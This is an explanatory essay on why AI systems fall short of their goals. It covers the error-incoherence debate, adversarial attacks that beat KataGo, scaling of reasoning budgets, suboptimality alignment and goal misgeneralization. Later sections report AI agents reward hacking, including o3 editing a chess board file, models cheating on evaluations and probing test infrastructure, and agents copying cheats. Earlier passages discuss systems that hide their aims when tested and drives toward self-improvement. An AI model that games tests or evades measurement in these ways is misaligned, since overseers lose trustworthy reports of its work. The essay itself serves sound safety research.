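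*Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the error, each summed over all questions. It is 0 if every mistake is consistent and 1 if all the error comes from inconsistency.

When the first of three options is correct, the correct answer can be written as $(1, 0, 0)$. A model that always chooses the second option answers $(0, 1, 0)$, so its squared bias is $1 + 1 = 2$ and its variance is 0. A model that chooses each option a third of the time has an average answer of $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$, so its squared bias is $\tfrac49 + \tfrac19 + \tfrac19$, or about 0.67, and its variance is also about 0.67.

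| Answers over many attempts | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Each of three options a third of the time | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Correct 90% of the time, otherwise the same wrong option | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The last row shows a drawback of error-incoherence, which can be high even when a model is nearly always right. If a model sometimes answers a question correctly and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, its error-incoherence on that question equals its accuracy. Improving from 50% to 90% correct cuts the error by four fifths but raises error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.9.

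Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all since superseded by newer models. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (the GPQA benchmark), general knowledge questions (MMLU), 500 programming problems from SWE-bench, and questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would object to being disconnected. For the programming problems, they recorded which of the software's tests each solution passed. They collected at least 30 answers to each question, enough for stable averages. For the multiple-choice questions, their main results use a version of the split based on logarithms of probabilities, but squared error gave the same pattern.

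### Longer reasoning and larger models

The clearest finding is that errors were less consistent on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held for science questions, programming and safety questions. In the most extreme example shown, Sonnet 4 was asked a question about being disconnected and switched between two answers on almost every attempt.

Longer reasoning also tends to go with harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues made a second comparison within each question, between attempts above and below the median length. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer attempts. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation based on the questions rather than the models. A short argument may be able to plausibly justify only one or two of the options,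 whereas a long one can justify almost any of them. The experiment cannot exclude this explanation, although the correlation would still be useful for predicting when errors will vary.

Unlike natural variation in reasoning length, instructing the models to reason for longer improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget allows more backtracking and correction. Averaging several answers helped more. With up to 32 answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. For the model that chooses each of three options equally often, averaging 32 answers would reduce the variance from 0.67 to 0.02 but leave the squared bias at 0.67. Agents can seldom do this when they act in the world, because they cannot undo an action and try again.

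The results for model size are mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped general knowledge questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. As models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on the easier questions but less consistent on the hardest group, though the researchers describe the latter trend as noisy. Reasoning length predicted the consistency of errors better than model size did.

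The paper also includes an earlier survey by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of its authors. Four people listed 60 AI models, animals, well-known humans and organizations. Five others ranked them by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence, meaning how well each one's behaviour fits a single goal. The entities judged more intelligent were generally judged less coherent. The survey measures people's impressions of very different things, and a large company may seem incoherent only because it has many goals.

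### Transformers that imitate an optimizer

For a more controlled test, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to act as optimizers. Their task was to find the lowest point of a smooth four-dimensional bowl that is much steeper in some directions than in others. A conventional program moved downhill in steps of fixed length from 20,000 random starting points. The transformers, which had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, learned to predict the program's next step from its current position, written out digit by digit. The researchers then ran each transformer for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 new starting points and measured where it ended up.

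Larger transformers finished closer to the lowest point, but bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. If that were true in general, the remaining errors of a strong system would mostly be failures of search rather than of goals.

The experiment supports this less well than it seems to. Each transformer always wrote its most probable digits, so it would follow the same path every time from a given starting point. The measured variance is the spread of end points from different starts, not inconsistency between attempts at the same task. For example, suppose a model moves along a line toward a lowest point at zero but always stops halfway. From −1 it ends at −0.5, and from 1 it ends at 0.5. These average to zero, so the split assigns all of the error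 to variance, even though the model makes the same mistake every time.

In *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM points out that the smallest transformers were biased because they could not follow the path, not because they tended to go somewhere else. A fall in bias is therefore not evidence that the transformers had acquired a better goal.

RobertM also disputes the paper's statement that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". In the Gemma 3 family, for example, error-incoherence on general knowledge questions fell with size in four of the five difficulty groups. Sohl-Dickstein replied that incoherence clearly rises with intelligence or size in two of the three main settings, the survey and the imitation of an optimizer, and that the overall conclusion is only that greater intelligence does not reliably make errors more consistent. That conclusion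 is reasonable, but the measures in those two settings are the hardest to connect with repeated attempts by a language model.

### From inconsistent errors to goals

Hägele and colleagues infer that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They recommend giving more weight to research on rewards that fail to capture what developers want, since models might consistently pursue those rewards. Their measurements of bias and variance are not enough to support the prediction about failures, because neither quantity corresponds to a kind of goal.

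When a search fails in the same way every time, the error counts as bias. On large boards, the Sokoban network failed at long corridors because a signal faded with distance. In repeated tests, its errors would be almost entirely bias, as would those of a network with the goal of putting the boxes somewhere else.

A model can also choose inconsistently while pursuing a stable goal. Suppose a question has one correct answer and ten wrong ones, the wrong answers all advance the same unintended goal equally well, and the model picks among them at random. Its squared bias is 1.1 and its variance 0.9, for an error-incoherence of 0.45. A model with no goal that guesses among three options gets 0.5, as in the table. The two scores are close, even though the first model is wrong every time because it pursues the unintended goal.

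RobertM objects that the paper ignores the possibility of an AI system that hides its aims. Sohl-Dickstein answers that such a system would consistently achieve the same unwanted outcome, so it would appear as bias. This is true only if the system's aims affect its answers during the measurement, because a system that behaves well whenever it might be under test adds nothing to the measured bias or variance.

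A ratio also doesn't show how large the errors are. RobertM describes a model whose variance is 0.001 and whose bias is one millionth. It is almost completely "incoherent", but that is no reassurance about what a very capable system could do. Sohl-Dickstein would still prefer such a model, because any unwanted goal it pursued would be unlikely to last over time or to be the same in different copies. That helps against plans that require many steps or many copies working together, but it offers little protection when a single action can do serious damage.

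The paper also argues on theoretical grounds that language models are dynamical systems, whose state changes step by step, and that vanishingly few of all possible dynamical systems optimize a fixed objective. RobertM replies that systems that write grammatical English are also vanishingly rare, yet training routinely produces them. Sohl-Dickstein agrees that almost every interesting property is equally rare, and concludes that developers have to work for each one. But developers do work to make agents pursue tasks over long periods, so rarity alone is no reason to expect this property to lag behind the others.

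The critics changed how the researchers present their work. In a reply to RobertM's post, one of the researchers conceded that "coherence" had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise, and agreed that parts of the text overstated the implications for alignment. Hägele and colleagues used "incoherence" in the abstract they submitted to the ICLR conference, then replaced it with "error-incoherence" in the revised paper. Sohl-Dickstein apologized for the accompanying blog post, calling parts of it sloppy, but defended the paper.

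*The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes experiments that would test the causes of failure more directly. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of tokens earlier, fail to look for information it could have got by asking one question, or have everything it needs and still prefer the wrong action. To tell these apart, researchers could rerun failed cases with the instruction repeated just before the decision. If the agent still fails, they could prompt it to gather more information before acting. Failures that persist after both changes are the most likely to reflect a wrong goal. The post predicts that forgotten instructions account for most of the inconsistency in long tasks, but it reports no experiments, and an agent that fails even after both changes might simply be bad at planning.

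## Does greater capability remove the shortfall?

The language models in those experiments were not the best in the world at their tasks, so stronger systems might not fail in the same ways. Go is a good test of this, because Go programs have been far better than any human for years.

A system can be better than any person and still fall short of optimal. If the best human courier delivers 70 of the delivery robot's 100 parcels and the robot delivers 80, the robot is superhuman but still 20 short. Nobody can calculate how far a Go program is from perfect play, because the game has about $10^{172}$ possible positions. But a perfect player who took black and white equally often would win at least half of its games against any opponent, counting a draw as half a win. So a program that loses much more than half of its games to some opponent is far from perfect, even if it has defeated many champions.

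### Attacks on KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such an opponent for KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo combines tree search with a neural network that learned by playing against itself. Its strength depends partly on the number of *visits*, roughly how many positions it examines before each move.

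The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict replies but could not see the network's parameters. It first played early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

The first adversary got KataGo to end the game by passing when the scoring rules gave the adversary more points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped it completely. The researchers then trained another adversary against the patched program, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training, and it found a more serious weakness. This adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring.

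This *cyclic attack* won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting that Wang and colleagues estimate is much stronger than the best human players. A perfect player in KataGo's place would have won at least half of those games. In a typical loss, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The adversary is a poor Go player, and amateurs beat it easily. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy by studying its games and then used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help.

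The attack measures KataGo's worst case. Ordinary opponents almost never steer a game toward such a ring, so the weakness has little effect on KataGo's usual results. Self-play did little to train it on these positions, much as Leela's training probably gave it little practice with the sacrifices it finds and then rejects.

### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions where the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired program, and the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the same attack.

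In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences, including this one on later versions of KataGo. A KataGo network from May 2024 had more than twice as much of the special training, but a new cyclic attack still won 56% of games against it at 65,536 visits. Another attack exploited an unrelated flaw in a slightly older network, which repeatedly gave away two stones for no benefit. It won 91% of games at 512 visits but worked less well against deeper search.

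For the second defence, the researchers alternated over nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. Each defender learned to beat the attacks it had seen, but the last adversary still won 42% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. An adversary trained separately, with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The repeated training had therefore made KataGo harder to exploit with little computation when it searched deeply.

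KataGo's developer had suggested that the fault might be in its convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and may misjudge large groups. The researchers tested this by training a Go program that used a transformer instead. The program played at roughly the level of top human players with 32,768 visits, but a cyclic attack won 78% of games against it even when it used twice as many.

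Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself leaves these weaknesses in place. A program that only plays opponents with its own habits may settle into a "local equilibrium", in which neither copy exposes the other's mistakes. The opening section mentioned that in self-play the score may keep separating good play from better play. KataGo is a reason to doubt that this is enough, because a program can beat a copy of itself without fixing a weakness that the copy never exploits. Tseng and colleagues propose training against a much wider collection of opponents or letting a program update itself while it plays. They tested no program newer than 2024, so the win rates do not show how later Go programs would fare.

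### What does extra computation at run time buy?

More search helped KataGo, but only gradually. The cyclic adversary's win rate fell from 97% at 4,096 visits per move to 82% at one million and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance, but the overall decline is clear. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The extra search still relies on a network that misjudges the ring of stones, so KataGo has to search far enough ahead to reach the capture itself.

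For language models, the simplest prediction is that every additional block of computation gives a fresh chance of success. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) writes this as

$$s(K) = 1 - (1-q)^K,$$

where $q$ is the chance of solving the problem in one block and $s(K)$ is the chance of having solved it after $K$ blocks. If $q$ is 10%, ten blocks give a 65% chance. The gains shrink with each block, but they never stop.

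The paper points out that this formula does not account for progress within an attempt. A model may already have a good strategy for a proof and need more room to write it out. Suppose that each block gives a 10% chance of finding the strategy, and that the proof then takes five more blocks. The success rate is zero for the first five blocks, 41% after ten and 79% after twenty. Someone who tested budgets of up to five blocks would see no successes, however many attempts they ran, and might conclude that the model could not solve the problem.

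Measured curves differ by task. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, compares models at successive settings of their "thinking budget" and reports the gain at each step on a common ability scale. On the simplest such scale, a gain of 0.4 would raise a model's chance of solving a task from 50% to about 60%.

| Type of task | Gain from low to medium | Gain from medium to high |
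|---|---|---|
| Spatial and intuitive | 0.42 | 0.12–0.13 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Satisfying constraints | 0.17 | 0.21 |

Gains on logic and constraint tasks stay large as thinking increases, probably because a model can use the extra tokens to work through more cases or check its answer against the conditions. Spatial tasks benefit a lot from some thinking but much less from additional thinking. Questions about world knowledge also gained only 0.12–0.13 at the second step, which makes sense because a model cannot reason its way to a fact it never learned.

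In some tests, measured accuracy falls once the token budget is large enough. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two 32-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens on 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students. Accuracy rose from 28% for DeepSeek-R1-32B and 25% for s1-32B at the smallest budget, peaked at 12,000 tokens and then declined. Each problem is worth 1.7 percentage points, so a small decline is weak evidence of harm, but it still matters that accuracy stopped rising. Earlier studies had typically stopped at 8,000 tokens, below this peak.

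One of those models, s1-32B, is also a standard example of steady improvement. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), its scores rose when inserting the word "Wait" made it reason for longer. The two findings are compatible if they cover different parts of the same curve. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that "scaling" means only that performance varies with the budget, and that some methods can get worse as the budget grows. For example, a method that generates many answers and uses a learned judge to pick one depends on the judge's quality.

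### Ceilings that moved

A flat curve describes one model used in one way, and the next model may start well above it. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026. By June, Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The later score is for a second version of the tier, so the comparison may not be exact, but the revision is unlikely to explain most of the increase. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a similar jump in *The Epoch Brief*. The best models had trouble winning at Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, but half a year later they won more than nine runs in ten at its basic difficulty.

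The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, so it depends less on any single test. Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A line rising at that rate from o1-mini's score of 137 would have reached about 167 by 9 November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.2, released that day, scored 174, five points above the previous record.

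Small differences on this scale can correspond to large differences on a particular test. Opus 4.5 scored 150 and Fable 5 scored 162, so the change between them on FrontierMath's hardest tier came with a gain of only about 12 points, which is less than a year of progress at the usual rate.

AI systems have also solved problems that had no known answer. In November 2026, a research system that PSI built on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing. Linford (2026) reports in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that the system had the proof by the third day. People had failed to settle the question for 18 years, but that didn't mean a solution was out of reach.

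The size of a shortfall in one generation of models is therefore a poor guide to its size in the next, but its causes may persist. Developers trained KataGo for over a year to resist attacks on its weakness. This made the weakness harder to exploit, but the same kind of attack still worked.

The index cannot show how close any model is to the best possible performance, because it compares models with one another and has no top score. A model with a high score can also fail at other tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

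### Would a capable system improve itself?

Developers produced most of those improvements by training new models. Another argument is that a sufficiently capable system would not stay at a mediocre level, because it would have its own reasons to improve. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that goal-seeking systems will tend to model how they work and to improve themselves, "unless explicitly counteracted". In a talk on the same argument, Omohundro predicted that almost every sufficiently powerful system would converge on a particular architecture through learning and self-improvement.

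The reasoning is that a change to the system affects all its later decisions, so even a small improvement can add value many times. For example, the version of the delivery robot that accepts the first plan with a quality above 0.5 gets a net value of 0.73 per search. Raising the threshold to 0.859 would add about 0.13 per search. If rewriting its planner uses up 2 units of value, the total gain exceeds that loss after 16 searches.

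This gives the robot a reason to change only if its goal extends over those 16 searches. A system whose goal covers only the current task has less to gain. The system must also be able to consider such a change. KataGo's search compares only moves on the board, so it cannot consider retraining its network. Greater capability at Go would not alter that, but an AI agent that writes code and runs experiments might well have the option.

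The system also has to detect that it is falling short. KataGo put its chance of winning above 99% in games that it was about to lose, so its own estimates did not reveal the weakness. It took an outside opponent to do that. Shortfalls are easier to detect in some tasks. A route planner can often calculate a length that no route could beat, and if its own route is only 2% longer, a better one could save at most 2%. A language model can spend ten times as long on a sample of problems and check whether its answers improve. That would reveal a search that stops too early, but it could miss a flaw in how the model judges the results. In Epoch's test of AI research, the models that had never seen the SDPO paper had no such reference point.

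Even a system that has detected a flaw in itself may have good reason to leave it alone. The repair could fail, or it could change the system's goal, which would be a loss by the standard of its current goal. Some goals also conflict directly with improvement. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives as examples an AI system that aims to use as few resources as possible and one that aims to be as unintelligent as possible.

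Omohundro's argument is strongest for agents that pursue long-term goals, can change their own software and can measure the results. It suggests that such agents are unlikely to have a permanent, easily visible shortfall. They may still fall short of the optimum, because even an improved system has limited computation and may have blind spots.

### Do satisficers become maximizers?

A satisficer, which accepts any option above a threshold, might seem to be an exception, because it does not try to get more than enough. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that it is not a safe one. In Armstrong's definition, a satisficer is content once the expected value of some utility $U$ reaches a set level. If $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected value, then in general

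$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{an agent maximizes } U] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{an agent satisfices } U].$$

A satisficer sometimes takes a worse option than a maximizer, which always takes the one with the highest expected utility. If meeting the target takes a complicated plan and rewriting its own code is simple, the satisficer's easiest route to the target may be to turn itself into a maximizer. Armstrong allows an exception when other agents punish maximizers.

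Commenters objected that a satisficer that already expects to reach its target has no reason to change. The inequality shows that a maximizer would get at least as much, but the satisficer is indifferent to getting more. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer would also meet the target, while remaining a satisficer might not. But when both options meet the target, the satisficer finds the change acceptable and still has no motive to make it. Whether it changes then depends on how it chooses among acceptable options. If it takes the first one it finds, and rewriting itself is simple enough to come up early, it could become a maximizer without preferring to.

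One commenter constructed a case in which a satisficer does have a motive to become a maximizer. Sally wants an expected total of at least 9 paperclips and appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she refuses. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects $(8+9)/2 = 8.5$, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would refuse the 9 and get 10, so she expects $(8+10)/2 = 9$, which meets her target.

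Sally would have no reason to change her code if her target were 8.5. She could also get the same expected 9 paperclips without changing her code by deciding before the toss to refuse the 9. Armstrong accepted a similar point and concluded that a satisficer that chooses whole strategies in advance would often already behave like a maximizer.

Another commenter argued that satisfaction should be part of the utility function. If Sally places no value on paperclips beyond the ninth, a maximizer of that capped utility also expects 8.5, so she gains nothing by rewriting herself. Armstrong answered that such an agent is already a maximizer with a bounded utility, and that the disagreement was about words. But the two designs can behave very differently. An agent that needs only an expected 9 paperclips would accept a one in $10^{100}$ chance of $10^{101}$ paperclips, because the expected number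 is 10, while an agent with the capped utility would choose 9 for certain over that gamble.

Whether a real system keeps settling for less than the best outcome therefore depends on why it settles. A robot that stops searching early because examining plans takes a lot of computation has a reason to search longer once computation gets cheaper. A robot that stops early because it was trained with a pass/fail test may have no such reason, though its developers could still change the test.

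### Which gaps shrink?

Of the four comparisons in the opening section, the search shortfall depends most directly on capability. On a fixed problem, a faster planner with better judgement usually gets closer to the best plan by its own criterion. But some gap may remain, and people tend to give more capable systems harder problems.

The training shortfall need not shrink as models become more capable, because it compares a model with the best one the same procedure could have found. In the opening example, the robot delivered 80 parcels, and a luckier training run would have produced one that delivered 88. If a robot with a larger network delivers 90, and the luckiest run would have produced one that delivered 99, the robot delivers 10 more parcels than before, but the training shortfall grows from 8 to 9.

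Broader training should narrow the environment gap in normal use. It protects a system much less when an opponent picks the environment, as KataGo's adversaries did by steering games into positions it had not learned to evaluate.

The goal mismatch is least connected to capability. A more capable model may better understand what its developers want, which could help training give it the right goal. But a robot that already plans for beeps will still do so when its planner improves, and it may then miss more deliveries because of the same mismatch.

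## Can a system with the wrong goal behave well because it searches badly?

The delivery robot is one example, since it pursues beeps and is useful only because its planner never finds the basement. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer *pseudo-aligned* if it seems to have the right goal in training but has a different one, and they describe three kinds of pseudo-alignment.

In *proxy alignment*, the model pursues some other quantity that rises along with the base objective in training. For example, a cleaning robot might have the goal of sweeping dusty floors as often as possible. This keeps the floors clean until the robot finds that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. Another robot might have the goal of filling its vacuum cleaner with dust. Cleaning the floor is the easiest way to do that until the robot comes across the soil in a potted plant.

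In *approximate alignment*, the model's goal matches the base objective as closely as the network can represent it. A small network might store a slightly wrong definition of a delivered parcel. Hubinger and colleagues expect this kind of error to be smaller in larger networks.

In *suboptimality alignment*, a flaw or limit in how a system pursues the wrong goal makes it behave well. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose goal is to minimize the amount of matter in existence. Its model of the world wrongly predicts that cleaning destroys dirt, so it cleans the room and earns a high score in training. If it later learns that the dirt only moves to a bin, it no longer has a reason to clean.

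These kinds can overlap. The delivery robot is proxy-aligned, because beeps usually accompany deliveries, as well as suboptimality-aligned.

### How this differs from an honest mistake

Suppose another cleaning robot has the goal of a clean room, but its model of the world treats dirt under the rug as gone. Correcting that mistake makes the robot clean better, whereas correcting the mistake of the robot that minimizes matter makes it stop cleaning.

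Training tends to remove the first mistake because it lowers the robot's score. The second raises the score, because a robot with the same goal and an accurate picture of dirt would do no cleaning. Training could fix the goal instead, but there is little pressure to do so while the mistake keeps the score high. Hubinger and colleagues therefore say that training has selected such a system to make useful mistakes.

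### A five-part definition

*(Non-deceptive) Suboptimality Alignment*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a more detailed definition. A mesa-optimizer is suboptimality-aligned if:

1. Its goal differs from the base objective.
2. The strategy it uses in training still scores well on the base objective.
3. It does not use strategies that would serve its own goal better, because it lacks the knowledge or the ability to act on them.
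4. At least one of those strategies would score worse on the base objective.
5. If it gains new knowledge or new powers to act, it will switch to such a strategy.

The fifth part contains two triggers. The delivery robot gains knowledge if someone adds the basement to its map, or if it searches for longer and finds the route by itself. It gains a new power if it already knows about the locked basement and its owner gives it a key.

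The second trigger goes beyond the 2019 definition, which requires a defect in the model's own optimization. A robot behind a locked door may be making the best possible plan for its goal. It behaves well because the locked door leaves it no better option, so testing its planner would reveal no defect. The post's example is an office assistant that starts by only making suggestions in a group chat. As it does well, the company lets it send emails, then draft press releases and analyse confidential accounts. Each new task gives it more strategies, some of which may serve the wrong goal.

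In *deceptive alignment*, a model behaves well in training as a means to its own different goal. A suboptimality-aligned model can behave well without such a plan, and without being able to tell training from use, but its behaviour could change just as abruptly.

The post's author expresses considerable doubt, calling the post "my first attempt to seriously engage with AI alignment" and closer to a student's critical essay than a new framework. The author considers the fourth and fifth parts the hardest to satisfy and isn't sure how a model would come to meet the fifth. For example, finding a new strategy through a long search would require some memory of the strategies already examined.

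The post also describes a system that controls a city's traffic lights and has learned to keep queues short. When it gains control of the road signs, it sends drivers on long detours that shorten the queues but lengthen their journeys. The author admits a clear weakness in the story, which is that the city would keep measuring travel times and could correct the system. Neither the author nor the chatbots consulted could think of a truly catastrophic case, though the author adds that a more capable model might.

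### An example with two strategies

Suppose a system can use a simple strategy that scores 5 on its mesa-objective and 10 on the base objective, or a complicated one that scores 9 and 0 respectively. The system starts with the simple strategy, and each step of its search has a 0.001 probability of finding the complicated one. After $n$ steps, the probability that the system has found the complicated strategy is $1 - 0.999^n$, and its expected base score is $10 \times 0.999^n$.

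| Search steps | Chance of finding the complicated strategy | Expected mesa-objective score | Expected base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 5.4 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 9.0 | 0.07 |

On average, the system gets steadily better at what it is optimizing and worse at what its developers trained it for. The score of 3.7 is an average over runs that each score either 10 or 0, so an engineer who watches one system search for longer would see a sudden switch rather than a gradual decline.

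A strategy this easy to find would probably come up in training. Over 10,000 training episodes of 100 steps each, the system would find it in about 950 episodes and score 0 in each. Training would then tend to change the goal or make the strategy harder to find. For the problem to last until release, the strategy has to be much harder to find, or impossible in the training environment. If each step has a one in 100 million chance of finding it, there is a 99% chance that it never comes up in those million training steps. But if people give the released system a million tasks a day, with 100 steps each, it will find the strategy at least once on about 63% of days.

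Too little search is also a problem. Suppose the system starts without the simple strategy, has a 5% chance of finding it at each step, and scores 0 until it does. Its expected base score is 4.0 after 10 steps, peaks at 9.1 after about 77, and then falls as the system becomes more likely to have found the complicated strategy.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that something similar holds far more generally. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that pursues a fixed objective based only on outcomes causes a catastrophe. To prevent this through the objective alone, designers would have to supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount produces valuable results.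 For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the whole world.

Their argument depends on the vast majority of outcomes being worth almost nothing to the designers. In such a world, an agent that optimizes hard for the wrong goal nearly always produces a bad outcome. The two-strategy example depends on a similar assumption. If the complicated strategy scored 12 on the base objective instead of 0, more search would raise both scores.

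### Keys, chests and coins

The best-known experiments on learned goals use simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents in mazes containing keys and chests, an environment Barnett had suggested in 2019. Opening a chest used up one key, and agents were rewarded only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agents still went out of their way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

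Whether an agent's wrong goal shows in its behavior depends on the game level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers an agent that values keys for their own sake. In most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, it collects keys a little too early but still opens chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, it usually makes long detours for keys, which lowers its score.

In another game, CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When Langosco and colleagues moved it, the agents generally ran past it to the end. When they also made the end wall passable, the agent went through it in all 114 trials. But the *critic*, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different wrong targets, so the agent may not have had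 a single goal.

Varying the coin's position during training made the agents much more likely to go for it, even when it was placed randomly in only 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in new levels.

These experiments show that an agent can score well in training while pursuing the wrong goal, but they do not show that poor search was hiding the problem. The researchers changed the environment and left the agent's ability alone, so an agent that runs past a coin is planning no better than it did in training. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

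### What happened when agents became more capable

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, directly varied the ability of agents trained in four simulated settings: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. Each agent learned from one of nine flawed rewards, and the researchers then measured its performance on the reward they intended. In most comparisons, they enlarged the networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting.

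In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents got better at earning the flawed one, and in four of those it fell abruptly. For example, one agent controlled a car joining a busy motorway and earned reward for high average speed, although the real aim was short journeys. Smaller networks merged the car into the traffic, which slowed the other vehicles slightly. Larger ones stopped it on the slip road, which kept the average speed high but left its passengers stuck. This change in behaviour resembles the switch from the simple strategy to the complicated one.

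The other four cases showed no such fall. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for keeping a plane alive without shooting and used the ordinary game score as the true reward. Agents with larger networks shot less but flew better and survived longer, so their game scores rose. Some agents, however, found a bug that froze the plane at the start, letting it survive without doing anything. Greater ability is therefore harmful only if the strategies it makes available are bad.

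In these experiments the reward itself was wrong, so training pushed every network toward the wrong objective. In suboptimality alignment, the model ends up with a different objective even though it was trained on the right one. Pan and colleagues show that greater ability can turn a harmless mismatch into a harmful one, but they don't show how often a mismatch survives training on the right reward.

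### Cheating by language-model agents

*Reward hacking* means exploiting a flaw in a score instead of doing the intended task. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a well-known 2025 test in which Palisade Research told language models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 never won a normal game, but in 88% of its runs it tampered with the game's environment, for example by editing the file that stored the board. The earlier o1-preview attempted something similar in 36% of 123 runs. The newer model cheated more, as we would expect from the two-strategy example, but its training had also changed.

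By 2026, cheating was common in tests of ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks each. With the basic prompt, 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating, such as looking up published solutions, and only one model never cheated. Rules against cheating and warnings about the consequences cut the overall rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more with them. The models that still cheated relied less on web searches and more on probing the test's infrastructure. An agent whose goal stays the same may therefore turn to another bad strategy when one is blocked.

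*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) comes closest to testing the new-knowledge trigger. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models, agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a cheat marked as accepted. Most also copied cheats marked as rejected. The models were the same, so greater ability can't explain the change.

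New knowledge may not be the whole explanation, because an accepted cheat shows agents how to cheat and also suggests that cheating is allowed. Vaid then gave agents a new problem and an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. The old trick was for a different problem, so the agents had probably learned something more general, such as what kind of behaviour was acceptable.

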